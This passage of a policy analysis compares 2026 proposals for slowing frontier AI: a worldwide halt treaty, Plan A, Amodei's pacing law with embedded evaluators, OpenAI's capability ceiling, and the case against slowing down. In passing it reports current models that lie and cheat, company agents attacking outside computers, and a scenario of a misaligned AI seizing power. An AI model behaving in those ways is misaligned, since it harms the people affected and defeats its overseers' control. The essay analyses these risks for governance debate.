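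In August 2025 they judged that running existing models couldn't do much to bring superintelligence closer, so their draft concentrated on stopping new training. They warned that once AI could do a substantial part of AI research, governments would also have to control how people run models, which is more invasive than controlling training and may prove impossible. Their judgment about existing models looks weaker now, because by late 2026 METR attributed most of the acceleration it found at Anthropic to the use of AI. A halt that began today would probably need stricter rules for the newest models than the draft contains.

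### What to do with chips and ideas

Two of Plan A's authors, Kokotajlo and Larsen, commented on the MIRI draft before its publication. The plans have much in common, but Plan A allows capabilities to rise and data centre construction to continue.

The MIRI draft also lets chip production continue, but the Executive Council may cap it so that nobody can stockpile enough to break out of the agreement quickly. Some supporters of Plan S, the worldwide shutdown that Plan A rejects, would go further and destroy many existing chips, the factories that make them and the machines inside. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild, but they would keep the chips because existing AI is useful and they think inspectors can monitor it. One Plan A author thinks dismantling the industry is plausibly as good as Plan A, but worries about cheating. A covert project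 with 100,000 chips, which would gain little while chips are plentiful, might gain a great deal if hardly any others existed.

The two plans differ most over research, because Plan A would publish almost all of it and the halt would restrict it. The argument for restriction rests largely on how fast algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability to a third every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and 16 unregistered chips could train it in a week. Inspectors would have to look for ever smaller clusters and eventually for ordinary computers. A single discovery can also bring a sudden jump. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of progress.

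Plan A favours bigger data centres over better algorithms, and argues that companies would search less eagerly for new algorithms if they had to publish them. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* adds that the world could learn which methods are frightening and stop using them. The incentive argument is not very convincing, since Google published the transformer freely and its rivals built their businesses on it. A comment under Mowshowitz's post argues more convincingly that sudden leaps which work with little compute have been rare. Restricting research still wouldn't remove the danger. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice a large secret effort, but concede that a few people with ordinary hardware might develop a different kind of AI unseen.

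If most improvements in algorithms depend on large experiments, governments could slow them without banning any research. A proposal between the two plans would therefore heavily restrict the supply of compute without directly restricting research on algorithms. One supporter guesses that this alone would often gain 15 to 30 years. No government would have to police ideas, and few spare chips would accumulate. But algorithms would still improve. Even if the shortage of chips slowed research so much that a threefold gain took three years instead of one, the computation needed for a given capability would fall about 1,500-fold in twenty years. Sixteen chips could then do in half a day what takes them two years now. Governments would have to keep tightening the limits on chips, and researchers would have to solve alignment before those limits became impossible to enforce.

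### What the decades would be for, and what happens if the deal fails

Plan A relies on AI systems to do most of the alignment research. Scher and colleagues think this might work but call it an irresponsible gamble. Systems weak enough to be safe may be unable to solve the problem, and stronger ones may already be misaligned. They would rather give human researchers as long as they need, while governments work on unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power. Current models lie and cheat in ways nobody can reliably prevent, so researchers would have plenty to study without more capable ones. But solving these problems may not teach them how to align a superintelligence.

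Some supporters of a long halt hope to use the time to produce smarter researchers by selecting or editing embryos. They think the methods could be ready within a couple of decades. The children would then have to grow up, so the plan would take perhaps forty years, and it depends on unproven biology.

In *Plan A*, a follow-up post on further research, Larsen (2026) complains that nobody has publicly worked through a rival plan as a scenario in nearly as much depth. This is a fair criticism of the halt. MIRI has written a more detailed treaty than the AI Futures Project has, but it has not described how year fifteen would differ from year five. *Plan A* suggests that after a decade-long halt, governments would probably adopt something like its own proposal anyway.

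They also think a shutdown agreement could plausibly collapse within ten years. In the worst case, the world would then resume the race in the middle of a war or with a large stock of unused compute. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement may not last long enough. Leaders might one day have to choose between keeping the agreement, at the risk that a covert project builds superintelligence, and taking the risk of ending it and building superintelligence themselves.

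However, Plan A could collapse too, and an early collapse would do more damage under Plan A than under a halt. If a halt failed after three years, developers would restart from roughly the models they had when it began, with few new algorithms if the research ban had held. If Plan A failed after three years of scaling, they would restart much closer to superintelligence and with far more compute, although with more alignment research done. If the agreement lasted ten years, Plan A would benefit from an enormous amount of AI labour on alignment, provided that people could trust the results. The risk of collapse therefore counts against a halt mainly for those who expect an agreement to last long enough for that labour to make a difference, but not long enough for human researchers to solve alignment without it.

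## A slower pace set by companies and national law

Dario Amodei's plan can start without China's agreement, which Plan A and a worldwide halt both require. Under his plan, Anthropic would change its own practices, Congress would bind every American frontier company by law, and the democracies would try to reach terms with China while keeping their lead. Amodei says the steps need not come strictly in that order.

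### Why start at home

People have called for a pause since 2023, but Amodei thinks it made little sense then. The models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world and had little ability to deceive, so he compares work on their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Like supporters of a halt, he thinks current models give researchers plenty to study. He believes even an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, provided developers spent the time on alignment.

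*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes Amodei's argument that China is the reason not to slow down further. Amodei expects projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party to run the alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent. Even if those projects avoided the risks, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. He therefore considers a Chinese lead dangerous whether alignment is hard or easy, and thinks democracies can slow down only by the length of their own lead. Anthropic argues elsewhere that this lead rests on compute and that America mainly has to avoid squandering it. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei also supports three bills in Congress meant to restrain Chinese AI.

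Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), uses rough numbers to explain why a worried company might refuse to stop alone. Suppose it thinks things have an 80% chance of going well if it builds the technology quickly, but only 60% if a rival does. Stopping alone then makes a good outcome less likely, while slowing everyone down makes it more likely. The reasoning is valid, but every company in the race can believe it has the same 20-point advantage over its rivals.

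Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. A better model doesn't supply the factories, minerals and engineers that drones require. And if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh all of those, he asks why anyone should assume that Washington would still control it. If Bauschard is right, that supports slowing down more than Amodei proposes, because a country that can safely fall a little behind can give up more than its whole lead to work on safety.

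### Three steps and five principles

Amodei's September essay proposes, as a first step, that each frontier company admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. SMARTmania's *Šéf Anthropicu varuje* adds that they would have their own badges and laptops and could publish findings without the company censoring them. Amodei based the idea on the supervisors that banking regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic immediately committed to the step. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the same, while Elon Musk replied "Dario is right" without adopting any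 particular policy.

In the second step, frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They need the government's help because agreements between competitors to hold back their products may violate antitrust law. The third step extends coordination to authoritarian governments as far as possible, starting with goals everyone shares, such as keeping AI from helping anyone make biological weapons.

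The November essay turns most of the second step into an outline for a federal law. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes all five of its principles, which would apply to companies at or near the frontier:

1. **Risk assessment.** A company assesses the risks when it starts training a new frontier model and when it starts using one internally, as well as before release. It discloses serious incidents.
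2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, test the models. The government can block a release, a training run or internal use that puts the public at unacceptable risk.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company has to admit them.
4. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** A much more capable model has to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before it can help to improve its successors.
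5. **Pacing the frontier.** The authorities can block models that reach set levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei wants the law to set minimum requirements, leaving states free to go further in most areas. A company that obeyed the law would still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness.

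The law would depend on someone being able to judge how dangerous a model is. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone can specify a risk report that a reluctant company couldn't game. He says Anthropic itself wrote one safety framework to satisfy a Californian law but actually works by another. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland, who co-wrote Plan A, supports the first three principles and the power to block models. But he expects officials to have to make contested judgement calls, because the science of risk assessment is so poor. Instead of the fifth principle, he would cap the compute that companies may use for AI research. The cap would slow harmless research too, but a regulator could apply it without deciding whether any particular model is safe.

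### How the waiting period works

AI companies have used AI for years to write data-filtering code or make their chips' calculations more efficient, and Amodei doesn't object to that. He thinks it would be dangerous for a company to let models build their own successors, generation after generation, without human involvement or understanding. The waiting period is meant to draw a line somewhere between these extremes by giving people time to examine a new model before it shapes the next one.

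How much the rule slows a company depends on how much AI speeds up research. Suppose a new model would let a company do research twice as fast as the old one. During a 60-day wait, the company does work that would have taken 30 days with the new model, so it loses 30 days. If the new model would make research ten times as fast, the company loses 54 days. The delay is therefore small while AI is a modest help and approaches the full 60 days as AI takes over the work, which is when Amodei most wants to slow progress. The company loses time again with each new generation of models.

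Using a model, Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These figures are medians of wide distributions, and they assume that the wait applies to every incremental improvement, which he calls generous. Amodei's wording covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company might avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps, unless the law counted those steps together.

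Anthropic is trying a shorter version itself. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. It may still use the model for safety and security work once it has checked that internal use is safe. Lifland estimates that doing this throughout the transition would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively.

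### What the companies held back in 2026

Anthropic also postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, from November to January. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. The company wanted better alignment and better protection for its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It will wait longer if it isn't satisfied in January. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and similar work, mostly from the pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference teams, and is moving more than 100 others.

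Smaller-scale research and development continued, and so did sales of new models. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November.

Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It would also be 12% to 23% of a 6-to-12-month lead over China, which he says the American lead rarely exceeds. But in Lifland's model, the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, an estimate Lifland thinks is slightly too low. This delay is much shorter than six weeks because research continued, so the company will begin pretraining with better methods than it had in November. Moving well over a hundred people away from capabilities work could easily slow the company more than the postponement does.

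Earlier in the year, Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from release between February and June. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as writing that the company probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so. OpenAI's pauses followed trouble with its own agents. SMARTmania reports that after the July attack, OpenAI suspended training of its largest planned model and locked away the weights of the model responsible. In September it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, which it says put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

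Amodei hopes other companies will follow such examples. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and he reports that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. OpenAI's quick decision to accept evaluators fits this account. But example alone should work much better for getting companies to accept evaluators than for getting them to slow down. A company gives up fairly little by accepting evaluators, and it gains ground if it keeps going when a rival slows down.

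Outsiders also have trouble telling whether a company has slowed down. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts, and that the company itself decides what counts as capabilities or safety research. The article accepts that Anthropic delayed something, because the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock-market filing of 26 October, where a false statement would carry legal risk. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wonders whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have moved on to later stages of training anyway. Another replies that after such a public statement, someone inside the company would expose a sham.

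Amodei proposes embedded evaluators to address this problem, and he considers them the key step for checking any promise about pace. They could see the training schedule and how staff use a new model during its 14 days. Mowshowitz thinks the companies have so far given evaluators less than the employee-like access they promised, because even a well-meaning company has trade secrets to protect.

### OpenAI's ceiling, and a request from employees

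A few hours after Amodei published his second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made their own proposal. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people. Amodei would hold a model back because its developer had not made it safe enough, but Altman and Brockman would do so even if alignment had succeeded perfectly, because something far beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control. The limits would rise as confidence in safety techniques increases and people themselves become more capable.

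They also want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, developers would mainly have to show that people can still monitor what the models are doing. The thresholds would be set using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, along with other evaluations. Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of ten means the model does about as well as if it were guessing among ten equally likely next words.

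The proposal leaves out most of what would make it binding. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, it doesn't set out where the first limit would lie, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, and it gives governments no specific role. Without inspectors or penalties, an agreement would leave the incentive to race unchanged. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The scale also has no obvious mark for human intelligence, which a limit relative to people would seem to need. Altman calls the proposal a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Amodei welcomed OpenAI's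 decision to publish its perplexity figures as a step towards a common measure.

The employees' statement of July 2026 came before both proposals. Its signatories asked for tools that would make a slowdown possible, but not for a slowdown itself. They include Amodei, Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and they disagree about what should follow. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes some of the comments they attached. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI doesn't know what form the tools should take and hopes they won't sprawl. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines would like companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved. On the statement's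 own site, *Pacing the Frontier*, Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence writes that this works only if it is international, and that doing it badly can make things worse. The statement is therefore weak evidence that people in the industry support Amodei's law or any other specific plan.

### Whether the rules would serve the companies

Critics are suspicious of a plan for regulating AI that comes from the head of an AI company. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Amodei is very worried about AI but not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing. He also finds the comparison with bank supervisors misleading, since they are effective only because serious penalties back them. This was a fair objection to the September essay, and the November essay partly answers it by proposing that the government have the power to block training and deployment.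 But Congress would have to pass a law to create that power, and President Trump opposes slowing AI. Sanders and Casar propose a superintelligence ban with much harsher penalties. SMARTmania reports that companies that evade the ban could be liquidated and individuals imprisoned for up to twenty years.

Others think the rules would protect the companies that are already ahead. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that only large, established firms could bear the cost, and reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. The magazine also doubts the independence of METR, which it says gets some of its funding from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

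These objections are stronger against some parts of the plan than others. An exemption that let a few companies agree on how fast to compete could be abused, but a law that set the same limit for all of them would need no exemption. Rich companies can pay for audits and evaluators more easily than new ones can, although the rules would cover only firms at or near the frontier, which already need enormous sums for compute. The waiting period, by contrast, hurts the leader most, because its new models are the ones that advance the frontier. Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the second essay, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A large index provider was adding the stock that day, which forced some funds to buy it, so the rise may not show that investors expected the plan to cost the company little.

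### How much time a lead can buy

The American lead, *L*, is the number of months by which China would reach a given capability after the United States if both went at full speed. If dangerous capabilities are 24 months away for the American companies, China needs 24 + *L* months. The Americans can therefore delay by at most *L* months without being overtaken, whether they stop completely for *L* months or go more slowly for longer. If the lead is 6 to 12 months and they delay by three years, China would get there 24 to 30 months before them.

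By the same calculation, a company that slows down alone can delay by no more than its lead over the next American company, a few months at most, without falling behind. This is Plan C in *AI 2040*, in which the leading company uses some of its lead for safety. If a law slowed all the American companies together, they would not have to worry about one another and could use the country's lead over China. The waiting period that Amodei proposes would fit within that lead, using between 30% and 80% of it by Lifland's estimate of 3.5 to 5 months.

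But Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, and a lead of 6 to 12 months would cover one year at most. His plan therefore depends on China slowing down too. This might happen without an agreement if Kokotajlo is right that Chinese progress piggybacks on American progress. *America First* likewise argues that slowing the American companies would probably also slow other countries' open models, which trail them by some months.

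Suppose that a share *a* of Chinese progress is independent and the rest matches the American pace. If the Americans take *T* months to make 24 months of progress, China makes *aT* months of progress independently and 24(1 − *a*) by following. China catches up when these add up to 24 + *L*, where *L* is the American lead in months. This gives *T* = 24 + *L*/*a*, so the Americans can delay by at most *L*/*a* months before China draws level.

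| Independent share of Chinese progress | Longest delay with a 6-month lead | Longest delay with a 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6 months | 12 months |
| Half | 12 months | 24 months |
| One fifth | 30 months | 60 months |

If half of Chinese progress depends on America's, the American lead allows for the year or two that Amodei wants. Nobody knows the true share. *America First* relies on one researcher's rough estimate and notes that his confidence in it is unclear. The share that doesn't depend on America would probably rise during a slowdown, since Chinese companies with less to copy would do more research of their own.

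The United States could also deliberately slow China's AI progress through sabotage and other means, as an American-led coalition does in Plan B of *AI 2040*. If the coalition halved the speed of Chinese progress, China would need 60 to 72 months to reach dangerous capabilities in the example above, which would leave the Americans room for a delay of three to four years. No other option without China's consent offers as much time. However, the coalition would have to hold a hostile nuclear power to half speed for five or six years, giving it strong reasons to retaliate. Lifland would turn to Plan B only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race regardless.

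Lifland has a more basic disagreement with Amodei about how long safety will take. Amodei believes developers can build AI safely and make the risks very small if they make the right choices, and he promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei explains neither why he believes this nor how he would find out he was wrong. Lifland thinks getting the risk very small will take many years, even with AI helping in the research. Since the American lead is much shorter than that, he concludes that the United States probably needs an international deal. He wants the country to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a deal.

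The second essay rarely mentions other countries, and Lifland infers from this that Amodei expects domestic measures to be enough. Amodei doesn't say so, and coordination with China remains his third step. The two could therefore agree on much of what Congress should do next year. But the order matters for the third step, because if the United States has already used up its lead on safety, it can't also use that lead to persuade China to sign an agreement.

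## The case against slowing down

Amodei's plan and Plan A both need the US and Chinese governments to accept limits on AI at some point. In the autumn of 2026, neither was willing to. Some opponents of a slowdown think this is reason enough to reject the plans. Others think the limits would be pointless or dangerous even if both governments agreed to them.

### Rivals would not stop

The day after Amodei published his September essay, a reporter asked President Trump whether the AI industry should slow down. Trump replied that the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). He said guardrails were possible, but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces". A day later he called the fears "a hoax" in a live phone call with Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief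 executive (The Straits Times, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). In November he told a summit of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that his government opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology and wouldn't allow it. He also called the technology "almost completely good", with some bad elements to manage carefully (News, *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*, 2026). Trump and his officials say "superintelligence" when they mean AI in general, so his objection covers far more than the systems that campaigners want to ban.

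Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also wants the United States to stay ahead in AI, calling its lead the best defence against Chinese models that attackers already use, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

Chinese leaders speak more warmly of regulation. According to the Chinese state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi Jinping told Trump in Shenzhen that their countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. But Beijing has not accepted any limit on its models' capabilities. A Foreign Ministry spokesman answered Amodei's essay by warning against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run Global Times called it a Cold War playbook. In Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back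 at calls to curb China’s AI development* (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society explains Beijing's difficulty by asking what cooperation would look like if the United States wants China's help with safety while denying it the best chips.

A commentary in The Brussels Times gives further reasons for China to refuse. Chinese companies seem to be closing the gap in advanced models. China is also adding generating capacity much faster than the United States, where local opposition blocked or delayed about 75 data centre projects in the first quarter of 2026. On OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many companies' models, the American share of traffic fell from around 70% to nearly 30% in a year, though much of the non-American traffic is cheap use and American companies still dominate the expensive end. If China agreed to a ceiling now, it would give up the race just as these advantages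 began to matter.

The two governments have reached some smaller agreements, but none of them slows anyone's research. In September they set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces their nearly identical statements. Bessent said the talks would also cover good practice in testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. In November the two presidents met and agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved. Three days before that meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions again.

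Beijing rejected Amodei's terms, which combine a slower pace with measures to keep the United States ahead. We can infer less from that refusal about how it would answer an offer of equality like the one in Plan A, since Washington hasn't made one. The harder problem is that each government may expect to win. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in making chips, and China's advantages in electricity could make its leaders just as confident.

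Suppose Washington and Beijing each value winning at 100, a safe tie at 50 and losing at 0. Washington puts its chance of winning at 80% and Beijing puts its own at 60%. They can't both be right, but racing looks worth 80 to Washington and 60 to Beijing, so both turn down the tie. Now suppose both also see a chance *q* that the winner loses control of what it builds, an outcome each values at −100. Racing is then worth 80 − 180*q* to Washington and 60 − 160*q* to Beijing, and both prefer the tie once *q* exceeds one in six. The numbers are invented, but they show that two overconfident rivals could still want a deal if they took the danger seriously enough.

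The argument about rivals counts against a unilateral slowdown, at least one that outlasts the American lead, but it shows only that a coordinated slowdown is unlikely to be agreed while these governments hold these views. An expert cited in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) says an agreement could be even harder to reach than the Cold War's nuclear arms treaties. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and Plan A leaves the deal to his successor, but by then there may be little time left to slow AI development.

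### Leaving it to each company

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, says he would support any company that slowed down because it feared its unreleased models. But he tells such companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He also thinks they have a selfish reason to be careful, since they could face enormous product-liability claims if their models enabled a damaging cyberattack.

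According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. He cited Meta's own decision to hold back a model over safety and security concerns.

Sacks is right that a company can delay a model without waiting for a law. But a company that delays alone can realistically do so for only a few months, as the last section showed, and liability is a weak deterrent against the worst outcomes. A company can't pay damages beyond what it owns, and after a catastrophe there may be no court to order them. This argument is also hard to reconcile with the one about China. If rivals won't stop, Anthropic has the same reason to worry about OpenAI as Washington has to worry about Beijing. Sacks's argument counts against a law or a treaty but favours voluntary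 delay by individual companies, which is the kind of slowdown that the argument about rivals counts against.

### The danger is overstated, or arrives slowly

Huang dismisses the risks of AI as overblown, but a slowdown might reduce his company's chip sales. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argue for the same view far more carefully in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to matter about as much as electricity or the internet did, and to change the world about as gradually.

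Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning starts from how new technologies spread. Narayanan's slides *AI as Normal Technology*, based on their work, describe three stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns the methods into products, such as an editor that writes code. During diffusion, people adopt the products and then slowly change how they work to make better use of them. Invention can be very fast while diffusion remains slow, and tests of a model measure only invention. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think people can stay in control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens quotes this claim in order to dispute it.

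In November 2025 the two wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for Asterisk with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen, who had forecast superintelligence within a few years in *AI 2027*. The text shows that the two groups disagreed less than their readers supposed. All five thought that "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and more cheaply, would probably not arrive before 2029. (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen's median forecasts were 2030, 2035 and 2033.) They also agreed that if it did arrive within a decade, it would not be a normal technology, that alignment is unsolved, and that nobody should rely on alignment as the last line of defence. The text does not propose a slowdown, but all five wanted independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, and governments able to notice a burst of secret progress. These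 proposals resemble the parts of Amodei's law that make companies more open.

The main disagreement is over recursive self-improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to run into limits outside the laboratory, because they think AI can become fully general only by learning from use in the real world. They admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this would be more likely if AI achieved recursive self-improvement. According to a commenter on *is ai as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan also said he would change his assessment considerably if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026.

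METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, is some evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view. It does not refute them, because METR measured well-specified tasks inside one company, and they don't claim that such tasks are hard to speed up. A bigger weakness in their case is that slow diffusion does not protect people from AI that can harm them without their adopting it. A hospital may take twenty years to trust an AI system with its patients, but an attacker can use AI against the hospital without its consent. OpenAI's agents attacked outside computers in July while the company was still testing them.

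If the danger is negligible, this argument counts against every slowdown, since even a mild one brings no benefit. Few people can be so sure, and for everyone else the argument's strength depends on how the slowdown is designed. Amodei's 60-day waiting period, for example, would set a company back only 10 days if the new model sped up research by 20%, as a believer in normal technology might expect, so the rule would do little harm if it proved unnecessary. The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, by contrast, would forbid training above a fixed amount of computation however slowly AI improved. The argument is therefore much stronger against a halt than against limits that respond to the speed of progress.

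### The power to stop AI everywhere

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue in their original essay that precautions against superintelligence can make other dangers worse. To stop anyone from building it, they say, governments would have to concentrate power and put AI under central control. But they worry more about people who use AI for terrorism, cyberwarfare, exploitation or attacks on democracy, and they think a society resists them best when many of its members have capable AI. They doubt that a compromise between central control and wide access would work.

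The powers needed to enforce a slowdown could be abused even if the regime's founders mean well. An agency that can stop AI development anywhere has to know where the powerful chips are and what their owners do with them, and it needs the means to shut them down. Without attempting a coup, officials could use the same powers to reward a friendly company, deny AI to the opposition, or exempt their own army and intelligence services. If a permit is worth billions, whoever issues it can demand favours in return, which gives officials a reason to keep AI scarce after the danger has passed. A president trusted with these powers would also pass them on to successors, and Trump has already written that the only safeguard the nation needs is a "strong and smart (high IQ) president".

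Supporters of a slowdown reply that racing concentrates power too, because it may leave one company or government with the only superintelligence. They also divide control between rivals. The draft treaty requires an American and a Chinese inspector to approve the same training run, which makes it hard for either government to cheat the other. But this gives citizens little protection from their own government. Washington and Beijing could agree to overlook what the other did at home, and both might find that convenient. Citizens' protection has to come from independent courts, which China lacks, and from published decisions, rules that treat all companies alike, and powers that lapse unless a legislature renews them.

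The objection is more serious the more a regime has to monitor. Amodei's law would apply only to the handful of companies that can afford to train frontier models, so it would require no surveillance of the public, although a government could still misuse the power to block a model. The draft treaty would apply much more widely, and a halt lasting decades would become more intrusive each year because, as algorithms improved, inspectors would have to look for ever smaller clusters. A short slowdown might end before anyone had to inspect a university's computers.

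The calculation in the first section leaves out human dictatorship, but it can show how large this danger would have to be to cancel the benefit of a slowdown. With its invented numbers, the chance of catastrophe is 20% if neither a slowdown nor a disaster comes first, and 5% if a slowdown does. The slowdown would therefore have to make an equally bad dictatorship 15 percentage points more likely than a race would. That seems too high for a law about a few companies, but not absurd for a worldwide halt that lasts forty years. This objection therefore counts most against long and badly designed regimes, and it hardly applies to a company that slows itself down.

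### Speeding up defence instead

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, would rather change which technologies advance fastest. He calls his programme "d/acc", for defensive, decentralised acceleration. Its supporters want to speed up technologies that make attacks harder, such as secure software and early disease detection, and to spread them widely so that no central authority has to protect everyone.

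In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin disputes the ending in which a misaligned AI kills humanity with biological weapons. He objects that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are today. If technology advances that quickly, he argues, people should also have far better protection against germs, hackers and manipulation. An AI trying to take over would then have to beat a well-defended world with many capable AI systems, which is much harder than surprising the world of 2025.

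The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes ambitious technology, commissioned two scenarios of alternatives to the race. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote both after interviews with experts, including Buterin. In one, decentralised groups drive progress in science, government and infrastructure, with an emphasis on defensive technology. In the other, developers build powerful "tool AI" with little ability to act on its own, and people get many of the benefits they hoped for from AGI without building it. The institute presents both as plausible under certain conditions and doesn't prescribe either.

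In late 2026, tool AI looks less like an alternative to a slowdown than it might have earlier. Companies already run swarms of agents, because an agent that finishes a job is worth more to them than a tool that waits for instructions. Keeping AI tool-like would require a rule that stops all companies from building more autonomous systems. Such a rule would itself be a coordinated slowdown, limited to one kind of AI.

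Defence also takes time. Suppose an AI model can find serious flaws in the software that runs power stations, and the operators need nine months to fix them. If freely downloadable models trail the frontier by six months, attackers get the same ability three months before the operators finish. If everyone's progress slowed to half speed, the same gap in capability would take twelve months to close, and the operators would finish in time. A slowdown that bound only the leading companies would shorten the defenders' head start, because the models behind them would catch up. Any plan that withheld the best models from defenders would shorten it too.

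In January 2025 Buterin himself suggested building chips that would let international bodies cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment, in case making companies liable for harm was not enough. His programme is an argument against unilateral slowdowns and bans broad enough to hold back defensive work. It gives little reason to reject a coordinated slowdown that leaves defenders free to use the best available models. It also can't replace a coordinated slowdown if one AI system might pull far ahead of the rest through recursive self-improvement, because defenders would then have nothing comparable to use.

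### Safety research needs frontier systems

Amodei and Plan A both say researchers learn little about alignment from models much weaker than the dangerous ones. The joint text by the *AI 2027* and normal-technology authors adds that wide use brings immediate benefits and teaches people about AI's weaknesses. If an early halt had prevented today's agents from being built, nobody would have learned from the July attack how a swarm of them behaves.

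Supporters of a halt answer that today's models already misbehave enough to keep researchers busy for years. That answer is much stronger now than it would have been in 2023, but a long halt would still prevent researchers from seeing the failures that appear only in more capable systems.

Researchers may need frontier systems to study, but that is no reason to build the next one quickly. If companies release a new generation every six months, a nine-month study of the current models is out of date before it ends. If a generation lasts a year, researchers have three months left to apply what they learned before the next one arrives. The argument is therefore a reason not to halt too early or for too long, but it also gives some support to a slower pace. It becomes less persuasive as AI approaches superintelligence, because researchers may not survive to study a failure that appears only in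 a system nobody can control.

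## The view that restraint comes only after a disaster

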